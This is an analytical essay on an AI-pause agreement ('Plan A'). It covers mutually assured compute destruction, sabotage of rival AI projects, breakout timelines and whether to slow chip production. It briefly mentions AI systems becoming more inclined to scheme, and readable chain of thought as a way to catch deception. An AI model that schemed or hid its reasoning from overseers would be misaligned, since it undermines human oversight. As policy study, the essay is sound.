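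An automatic pause could still do a lot of harm once hospitals, factories and armies depended on AI. A government might also trigger it deliberately during an unrelated dispute. But officials could use the pause to examine the evidence before deciding whether to destroy anything.

### Destroying compute under Plan A

Kokotajlo would use the encrypted messages and foreign data centres together, in case one method failed. If the chips needed a new message every hour, they would stop working within an hour of the messages being cut off. But politicians might not trust a technical control that somebody could hack or disable.

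Foreign data centres give each side a more obvious way to act. If the deal broke down, China could seize the American sites in Mongolia, and the United States could seize the Chinese sites in Canada. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before they could be captured, so their owner would lose them either way. He thinks seizing the sites is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia.

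The threat applies only to data centres built after the deal. MACD is meant to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal, so that a new race would not go faster than the old one. Destroying the new chips would therefore be useful even if the threat had failed to prevent the defection.

A defector could prepare for this. Davidson imagines it secretly disabling the shutdown controls, disrupting its rival's armed forces and flying in troops to defend its data centres. It could also plan to attack the other side's data centres as soon as anyone discovered its project. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the whole country that hosts its data centres and from the surrounding region.

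More parties would make this harder. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to destroy all of Europe's compute, but Davidson points out that China and Europe might defect together. The host countries would also gain the power to destroy data centres. Kokotajlo thinks the argument over who should have this power could prevent a deal.

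### Sabotage without an agreement

States might sabotage a rival's AI project even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate its rivals through AI, the rivals disrupt its project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and eventually with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter states from trying.

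"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM could be stable but would need care. It recommends that states set out in advance which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. MACD would write a similar threat into an agreement and make it much easier to carry out.

Jason Ross Arnold objects that AI progress is hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but it can't show that researchers inside have found a much better way to train AI. A state relying on MAIM might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was years from success. Inspections under an agreement would reduce this problem at declared sites, but would help much less with a covert project because rivals would still have to guess its progress from intelligence.

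### How much time strikes could buy

A model posted online in 2026 estimates how long military strikes would delay American or Chinese superintelligence. It works in four steps:

1. It sets the amount of effective training compute needed for superintelligence.
2. It projects each country's chips from Dean's forecast and Epoch AI's data, with China's share falling to 9% of the world's compute by the time of the strikes.
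3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how fast software improves with that compute.
4. It removes the destroyed chips and recalculates the date of superintelligence.

| Attack | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centres | 50% to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | Probably more than 90% of new supply for years | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
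| Data centres and factories together | Both of the above | A similar maximum delay, but late attacks work better |
| Repeated attacks | 90% of existing compute, factories, then 90% of the compute added each month | The longest delay |

In the model, an attack would likely delay superintelligence by one to five years, though no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three.

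Governments could also make up for some of the losses by pooling the surviving chips. In the model, a country can give 90% of its remaining compute to its leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This almost cancels the effect of attacking both data centres and factories. An attack on factories alone could leave the leading company with more compute than it would otherwise have had, if the attack frightened its government into taking chips from everyone else.

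The strikes would involve dozens of targets, many of them in the home territory of a nuclear power. China would find them especially difficult because it would have more targets to hit and less ability to strike far from home. It also relies on Nvidia chips, so destroying the factories that make them would set back its own AI.

The model may underestimate the delay because it assumes that the country under attack keeps building data centres as planned, when companies might refuse to finance or insure buildings that were likely to be bombed. It also shares the AI Futures Project's assumptions about research, so it can't serve as an independent check on breakout times. Still, even a one-year delay would be long compared with an open breakout that takes weeks.

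### Surviving factories and copied AI

Destroying more chips adds little delay if the factories survive. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the factories keep to their original schedule, the country regains its old stock in about 11 months, or 12 if the attack destroys 99%. At Plan A's early growth rate of fivefold a year, recovery takes about five months in both cases. The factories were going to make far more chips than the country already had, so the time to rebuild depends mainly on whether they can keep working.

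This is why Davidson thinks MACD would have to include chip factories and the robots that could quickly build new ones. Plan A puts both in special economic zones within the rival's reach. But including them makes retaliation much more costly, and so harder to threaten convincingly.

Destruction also can't undo what the defector has learned. The defector can copy its model weights to many places, and its researchers will remember their methods. It would need chips to run the copies, but it could use reserve, hidden or new ones. Its rivals couldn't reliably tell whether they had found every copy.

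With Davidson's speed-ups, a defector in an open breakout in 2033 would do about 25 days' worth of work each day, measured at the speed possible before the deal. Suppose the others cut the defector back to its original compute, but it has already copied everything. If they act after 3 days, it still has about 290 days of work left at that speed. If they act after 10 days, it has 115 left, and after 14 days only 15. In 2040, at about 600 times the original speed, the defector would do 25 days' worth of work in an hour.

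If some research steps take a fixed amount of calendar time, the defector would make less progress each day, so a delay would harm the other parties less. They would still do better to act on strong evidence in the first few days than to wait for certainty.

The table gives the response time that each kind of defection demands, with the defector's time ending at superintelligence.

| Kind of defection | Defector's time | Response time needed |
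|---|---|---|
| Covert project with 500,000 H100e | About 14 years | Several years, which leaves time to investigate suspicions |
| Covert project with 5.6 million H100e | About 2 years | Well under 2 years, including the time to find the site |
| Covert project with 500,000 H100e and methods that make its chips 30 times as productive | About 1 year | Months |
| Open breakout in early 2030 | Up to a year | Weeks or months |
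| Company secretly running a barred method in a licensed data centre, 2033 | 2 weeks to a month | Days, though its own government could cut the power at once |
| Open breakout in 2033 | 2 weeks to a month | A few days, to leave as much of the work unfinished as possible |
| Open breakout in 2040 | 1 to 19 days | Hours to a few days, perhaps with an automatic pause |
| Rebuilding after an attack that spares the factories | 5 to 12 months to regain the old stock of chips | Less than the rebuilding time, and much less if the defector has copied nearly finished AI |

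## Whether slower chip production lengthens or shortens breakout time

If an attack destroyed a country's chips but spared its chip factories, the country would regain its old stock in about five months, growing at Plan A's early rate. Chip production therefore affects how quickly a defector can recover, as well as how much compute it can seize on the first day. The effect of slower production on breakout time depends heavily on how much slower it is. It also depends on whether the defector acts openly or covertly, because a policy that slows an open breakout may leave a covert project closer to the lead.

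### Four policies

"Slowing chip production" could mean any of these:

- **Slower growth.** Factories keep working and the world's stock keeps rising, but by less each year.
- **A production halt.** Nobody makes new AI chips, but people keep using the ones they have.
- **Destruction of existing chips.** Governments buy or seize chips and scrap them.
- **Dismantling the supply chain.** Governments also scrap the factories and the machines that equip them, so that nobody can resume production quickly.

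Slowing or halting chip production does not remove existing chips. These policies can keep breakout time from getting shorter, but they can make it longer than it was when the policy began only as old chips fail.

The AI Futures Project's list of further research mentions agreements that would limit either a country's stock of chips or the flow of new ones. Under a limit on flow, the stock can keep growing. Plan A's figures imply that the world's stock doubles from 200 million to 400 million H100e during 2029, so factories make about 200 million that year. If they made the same number every year until 2040 and no chips failed, the stock would grow sixfold.

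A limit on chip production would also have to measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips. If factories made a fixed number of chips each year, but each year's chips were 40% faster than the last, the stock of computing capacity would grow about fiftyfold by 2040. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought research into better chips might matter most in a long shutdown, because several more decades of improvement would make AI progress much faster if the deal broke down. This reader wanted to ban the research and reduce the number of factories.

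Compute may grow more slowly than Plan A assumes, even without restrictions. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion. Investors do not know what return they would get on that spending. If the AI-driven growth that Plan A relies on does not come, a limit on chip production might change little.

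### The effect on an open breakout

If a defector's share of the world's chips stays the same, its stock grows as fast as the world's. Under the rule that research time varies as compute to the power −a, each year of growth multiplies breakout time by:

10^(−a × g)

Here g is the growth in compute that year, in orders of magnitude. With the AI Futures Project's best guess for the exponent, 0.78, the results are:

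- At Plan A's early growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, breakout time falls to about 29% of its previous value each year. The 80% interval for the exponent gives 23% to 42%.
- At 0.2, the middle of the plan's later range, it falls to about 70% each year, with an interval of 66% to 78%.
- At zero growth it doesn't change.

Lengthening breakout time requires a smaller stock. To double breakout time, members would have to cut the defector's stock to about 41% of its original size (28% to 46% over the same interval). To make it ten times as long, they would have to cut the stock to about 5%. These are large cuts for governments to agree on, although the cut to 5% is still far milder than the limits Scher and colleagues would put on unmonitored clusters.

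The table shows how long an open breakout would take in 2040 under different policies, assuming that one in 2030 would take a year. The last column also assumes that 5% of that year's work would take just as long with more chips.

| Policy from 2030 to 2040 | Stock in 2040, relative to 2030 | Open breakout | With 5% of the work fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's growth | 10,000 times | 7 hours | 19 days |
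| Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year throughout | 100 times | 10 days | 28 days |
| Factory output held at its 2029 level | 6 times | 3 months | 3.4 months |
| No production, and no chips fail | the same | 1 year | 1 year |
| No production, and 20% of chips fail each year | 11% | 5.7 years | 5.5 years |
| No production after governments destroy 90% of chips, and the rest last | 10% | 6 years | 5.8 years |

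The last column weakens the case for merely slowing growth. If some research steps take weeks regardless, slowing growth from Plan A's rate to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year adds only nine days to a breakout in 2040. Holding factory output at its 2029 level adds almost three months, and a full halt adds more than eleven months. If an agreement let compute grow a hundredfold before stopping it, most of the time it was meant to protect would already be lost.

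### The overhang argument

People used to worry about a compute overhang for a different reason. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an argument that some people concerned about AI made over the past decade. They thought developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need nearly all the world's computing hardware. A single breakthrough then couldn't release thousands of powerful AI systems at once, and society would have time to adapt. The page calls racing ahead "suicidal" because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

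Davidson shares the worry about idle hardware but would deal with it by not making the hardware. In his essay for Forethought, he compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds structures out of dry tinder to help people study the fire. His argument needs five premises:

1. Lawful compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040.
2. A defector can turn lawful chips to forbidden research almost immediately.
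3. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
4. A growing number of countries and companies have enough chips and software to attempt one.
5. If the deal fails, nobody destroys the extra chips in time.

He concludes that growth in compute makes the pause less stable and its failure more dangerous. The pause is less stable because a government that fears a rival's secret week-long explosion will be tempted to start its own first. Slower production would reduce this temptation. If an explosion takes a year, a government that discovers a rival's project after a month still has eleven months to respond, so it has less reason to strike on suspicion.

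Some of the premises are weaker than others. Redirecting lawful chips would take longer if a defector first had to get around Plan A's foreign data centres and encrypted messages, and the speed-up would be less than fivefold if some research took a fixed amount of calendar time.

The plan's figures illustrate the fourth premise. If a leading company has about 15 million H100e when it becomes able to complete an explosion in a year, the world's stock would be enough for about 27 such projects in early 2030 and almost 2,700 by 2033. Most owners would never attempt one, but inspectors would have to be sure about all of them. This part of the argument doesn't depend on calendar time, so it holds even if an explosion can never take less than a month.

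The AI Futures Project mainly disputes the fifth premise, since it relies on mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Slower production would make that threat more believable, because the retaliating country would have fewer data centres, factories and robots of its own to lose.

Slower chip production would also make retaliation more effective. Suppose a country has 400 million H100e, makes 200 million a year, and loses 360 million in the retaliation. If its factories survive but their output stays constant, it would need 1.8 years to replace the losses, compared with about five months at Plan A's early growth rate. If production had already stopped, the country would first have to restart its factories.

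### Why a smaller stock might favour a covert project

A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e is 0.25% of a world total of 200 million, and would be 0.0025% of a total of 20 billion. If governments destroyed 99% of the 200 million, the hidden chips would equal 25% of what remained in lawful use.

Having fewer chips elsewhere changes how strong a covert project's rivals are when it finishes, but not how fast it works. A project that needs 14 years with 500,000 H100e still needs 14 years if somebody scraps chips elsewhere, as long as it has the same methods and the same luck in staying hidden. Under Plan A, it would face rivals with expert-level AI and an enormous stock of chips, whereas after a long shutdown it might face nobody with comparable AI.

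In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why governments could not simply dismantle the chip supply chain. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he thought a covert project with 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot in a shutdown. In his example, it is 2040, the economy has recovered, and talks on how to restart AI research have stalled. The covert project has meanwhile improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100. It is a few years from automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. Kokotajlo did not think either policy was obviously better.

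The likelihood of his example depends partly on which chips the project has. The rule that gives 14 years for 500,000 H100e gives about 49 years for 100,000 original H100s. But if each of the project's 100,000 chips equalled ten H100s, it would have a million H100e and need only about eight years. So a project of this size could succeed by 2040 if it hid the newest chips or got useful methods from elsewhere, but probably not with old chips and its own research alone.

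The reader replied that building an AI smarter than anyone else's would not be enough to win. A covert AI would still need robots, factories and drones. In a world without advanced chips or robots, other countries would probably notice the construction and would bomb it. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could plan how to move a few per cent of the world's huge data centres out of easy reach, then connect itself to them and to a robot economy and drone army that already existed. On this view, a larger lawful stock of chips and robots better protects the covert project's rivals but also gives the project more to capture.

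The reply is strongest when the defector seeks power through industry. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no new factories, though a society used to having fewer computers might also have fewer vital systems to attack.

### Worn-out chips and replacements

If 20% of chips fail each year, about a third last five years. That roughly matches how long one reader believes AI chips last. At that rate, a covert project that couldn't replace its chips would slow down every year.

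The supply of replacement chips can decide whether a small project ever succeeds. Applying the 0.78 exponent to the shrinking stock implies that, at a 20% annual failure rate, a project that would take more than about six years with chips that never failed couldn't finish. The 14-year project would never complete more than about 40% of its work, while a two-year project would finish in about two and a half years. At a 5% failure rate, the 14-year project would take around 20 years. These figures are rough, because the rule wasn't designed for a stock that shrinks steadily, and a careful operator might keep chips working longer or store spares.

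A production halt would make replacement chips much harder to get. Under Plan A, by contrast, the world would add about 32 billion H100e in 2032 alone. If inspectors lost track of one in every 10,000, the missing compute would total 3.2 million H100e, more than twice the median estimate of what China could hide at the start of the deal. A covert project with that much compute would no longer be small by the standards of 2030, even though its share of the world's compute would be tiny. The published estimates cover chips that China diverts before or at the start of the deal, so anyone who uses them to defend fast growth must also assume that the authorities keep almost perfect control of new production.

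A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that hidden compute might also shrink because hiding chips could become more shameful over time, new staff or leaders might reveal them, and owners might sell them to a buy-back programme. Governments could then allow AI research to resume with much less compute in the world, which would limit its speed more reliably than Plan A would. This works only if the agreement lasts long enough for hidden stocks to shrink.

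### Better AI from chips or from software

Any AI progress an agreement permits must come from more compute, better software or both. Plan A relies mainly on more compute, which Davidson calls hardware scaling. His alternative, which he calls software scaling, keeps compute fixed and relies on better software.

Davidson accepts in his Forethought essay that hardware scaling has an important safety advantage. With plenty of compute, developers can use very large models that reason in a readable chain of thought, writing out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, which makes it much easier for people to check for deception. With less compute, developers may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read.

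Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe, unless they can ban them forever. Under Plan A, they would first develop capable, readable AI and have it work on the problem while the overhang grew. Under software scaling, a less capable readable AI would have to help sooner, but if something went wrong, there would be less spare compute to speed up the failure.

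Software scaling also carries the risk of leaks to covert projects, which the AI Futures Project gives as a reason for relying on compute while heavily limiting progress in algorithms. The size of the risk depends on how much of the new software reaches a covert project and works there. Suppose lawful research makes each chip 100 times as productive, and take the project with 500,000 H100e that would otherwise need 14 years. The shares below are of the gain in orders of magnitude:

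| Share of the gain that the covert project gets | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 14 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 50% | a little over 2 years |
| All | 5 months |

If governments got the same hundredfold gain by making more chips, the covert project would gain nothing unless it stole some of them. If the gain came from better software, the project might get 10% of it or less, provided Davidson's remedies, such as secrecy and methods that work only at large scale, all worked well. But software scaling would fail badly if the project even once stole methods that worked on a small stock of chips, because nobody could take those methods back.

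One weakness of Plan A is that companies must publish even the methods that regulators ban. Hardware scaling protects against leaks only if regulators also keep research into dangerous methods slow.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement told a story to explain why this might not happen. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about data that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has become smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that AI systems have become more inclined to scheme, and the President has to persuade other leaders to withdraw a technique that everyone now uses.

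The reader concluded that bureaucracy might slow software progress by a factor of two at most, whereas governments could control chips, factories and lithography machines far more competently because they are physical objects. This supports limiting chips, but it doesn't particularly favour Davidson's version, which also requires governments to control how fast software improves. It fits better with a variant another commenter called "Plan A*", which would let algorithmic research continue and rely on a severe chip shortage to slow it. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

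The effect of slower chip production on breakout time depends on how much researchers need large experiments. If they need a lot of compute to discover important methods, scarce chips slow both lawful and covert research. If a few clever people can find a much better learning method on modest hardware, limiting chips delays research less. The reader of the Forethought essay preferred growth in hardware partly for this reason, and inspectors can at least project that growth from factory output.

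Such a breakthrough could do more damage if there were a large overhang. As a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed, Plan A holds back software while compute grows, so a simple discovery could have a much larger effect than if developers had been using each improvement as it came. Under software scaling, lawful developers would already have used many of the easy improvements, but their AI would also be further along when a defector broke out, leaving the defector less work to do. Breakout time could therefore change even with a fixed stock of chips if the permitted software keeps getting better.

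### Safety research and support for the deal

Extra compute would also help the people trying to prevent a disaster. They could run more safety experiments, use AI to find weaknesses in networks and develop better ways to catch cheating. In Plan A's scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because of technologies such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI audits. In the comments, an author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI stops at the level of top human experts. If fewer chips delayed these tools, a covert project would have more time to finish undetected.

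One reader, who favoured the more theoretical work of MIRI and a few independent researchers, thought compute was basically useless for safety research and would stay so for decades. On that view, fewer chips would hold back AI companies without hurting the most promising safety work. But a chip shortage would hurt experimental safety research, which tests real models. Governments could reduce the harm by reserving a larger share of the remaining chips for that research.

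A shutdown might also be harder to sustain. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says the plan was written with sympathy for halting AI completely, but in the belief that such a deal would be unstable, so AI has to keep improving and people have to receive some of the benefits. Nate Soares, who would prefer a shutdown, thinks Plan A could be useful mainly if it produced evidence that persuaded leaders to switch to one.

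Growing incomes would give voters a reason to keep Plan A, but governments would have more to gain by breaking it as the stock of chips grew. Under a production halt, governments would have less to gain by defecting but might also have less reason to stay. A longer breakout time would be of limited use if the deal collapsed years earlier because voters were tired of it.

Stopping production in 2030 would also preserve the United States' ten to one lead over China in compute. With an exponent of 0.78, a Chinese breakout would take about six times as long as an American one. Under Plan A's shares for 2040, it would take only about one and a half times as long. Davidson sees China's growing share as one of Plan A's drawbacks. But a halt could be harder to negotiate, even though it lengthens everyone's breakout time, because Chinese leaders might refuse a deal that left them permanently exposed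 to an American defection.

### Dismantling the supply chain

The reader who proposed dismantling suggested that governments destroy much of the existing stock of chips and the factories that make them. Governments would also scrap the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the equipment for building those machines, and split up the teams that know how to do the work. The reader guessed that rebuilding all this and training leading AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could try to revive the agreement.

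Nobody in the discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement had a detailed study of rebuilding times, but China's experience gives some idea. A commenter estimated that China had been trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine since about 2019. The commenter also cited press reports that a team including former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, completed a prototype in 2025. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and the government aimed to reach that stage by 2028. If it meets that target, the effort will have taken nearly ten years, even with experienced staff, state support and access to parts of the existing supply chain.

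The comparison supports the lower end of the guess better than the upper end. China had to learn how to make these machines, while a country that had dismantled its industry could rehire people who already knew. It could also build older machines first, or save drawings and parts before the inspectors arrived. But if every country had scrapped its equipment, it would lack suppliers that China could still use. Rebuilding would also take longer the longer the agreement had lasted, because after twenty years many of the experts would have retired.

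A second commenter suggested including the older deep ultraviolet machines too, and buying back chips or moving them to other scientific work. This would gradually return new technology to about its 2005 level. Because it would affect all computers, it would be politically much harder than a ban on AI.

Dismantling factories does not by itself slow a defector that already has enough chips. If the United States scrapped every factory in January and seized its data centres in February, its open breakout would take as long as before, but it could not replace chips that failed or that other countries destroyed. A long delay requires governments to remove both the chips and the means of making them. They must also coordinate the removals so that no country gives up its factories while a rival keeps a large stock of chips.

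The reader who proposed dismantling the industry expected a stock-market crash perhaps two or three times as large as the one Plan A would cause. Others replied that the difference would be larger, because investors would expect a temporary pause to end, while destroying the industry would make a quick return to growth much less likely.

### Adding chips later

Davidson's final argument is that, because so much is uncertain, it would be better to begin with software scaling, since that mistake would be easier to correct. If people then found that they couldn't trust neuralese systems, they could bring more compute online and rely on hardware instead. If they began with hardware scaling and found that they couldn't detect violations or destroy data centres quickly enough, they would have to scrap factories and chips on which much of the economy depended, which governments would be very reluctant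 to do.

The choice depends on facts that should be clearer in a few years, such as whether inspectors can eliminate covert projects, whether developers can create methods that don't work at small scale, and whether governments would let AI carry out MACD. Waiting is therefore valuable if its drawbacks are small. If production stopped for three years and then grew at Plan A's early rate, a hundredfold increase would come about three years late, plus the time needed to restart the factories. Davidson acknowledges that the restart could be slow because specialist suppliers may close and staff may leave.

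The argument is convincing about chips but leaves out that software progress is hard to reverse. Governments can destroy a data centre, however unwillingly, but they can't withdraw a method once it has been published. If they want to keep their options open, they should hold back chip production without allowing much software progress to make up for it. This would mean slower gains in medicine, safety research and everything else for a few years. Plan A creates both problems, since it adds chips that are hard to remove and makes methods public.

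### When each side is right

Whether the extra chips are worth their risk can be written as a rough inequality. Let q be the probability that the deal fails and nobody removes the extra chips in time. Let b be how much those chips reduce the risk of disaster if the deal holds, and h how much they increase it if the deal fails. Growth in compute then reduces the overall risk if:

q < b / (b + h)

In his Forethought essay, Davidson considers two cases. If the ordinary race to superintelligence is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion can add at most one percentage point to that risk, so h is tiny. If the ordinary risk is 10% because bottlenecks would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one and make the risk much higher.

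Suppose b is 5 percentage points. If h is 1 point, growth is worthwhile if q is below 83%. If a fast explosion would instead raise the risk from 10% to 50%, h is 40 points, and growth is worthwhile only if q is below 11%. These values of b and h are invented, apart from the limit of one point. For comparison, one of Plan A's modellers gave about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken before 2040, though in some of those cases governments might still destroy the chips. People who agree about how chips affect research can therefore still disagree about chip production if they disagree about how dangerous the default is. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting compute instead of algorithms in Plan A would have some benefits, including easier enforcement.

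The table compares each policy with Plan A's growth. A covert project's "relative lead" means its position compared with lawful developers when it finishes.

| Policy | Open breakout | Covert project's absolute time | Covert project's relative lead | Works best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Still gets shorter, but more slowly | Little change, or longer if fewer new chips leak | Somewhat larger | The limit starts before compute has grown a hundredfold |
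| Production halt, with software also held back | Stays about the same, then gets longer as chips fail | Longer, because replacements are scarce | Larger | Open breakout is the main danger and the deal can last without rapid growth |
| Production halt, with software scaling | Gets shorter as lawful AI improves | Could fall from 14 years to months if methods leak | Depends on how much of the new software it can use | Secrecy holds and the new methods need a large scale |
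| Destruction of 90% of declared chips, factories kept | About 6 times its 2030 length, until factories replace the chips | Little direct change | Much larger | Inspectors have already found most hidden chips and can stop production |
| Destruction of 90% of declared chips and dismantling of factories | About 6 times its 2030 length, and longer as chips fail | Longer, and perhaps endless for a small project | Largest | Countries act together and can detect anyone rebuilding |
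| Plan A's growth | Shrinks to weeks or less | About 14 years for 500,000 H100e if methods and chips don't leak | Smallest | Inspectors control new chips, regulators control software and governments would carry out MACD |
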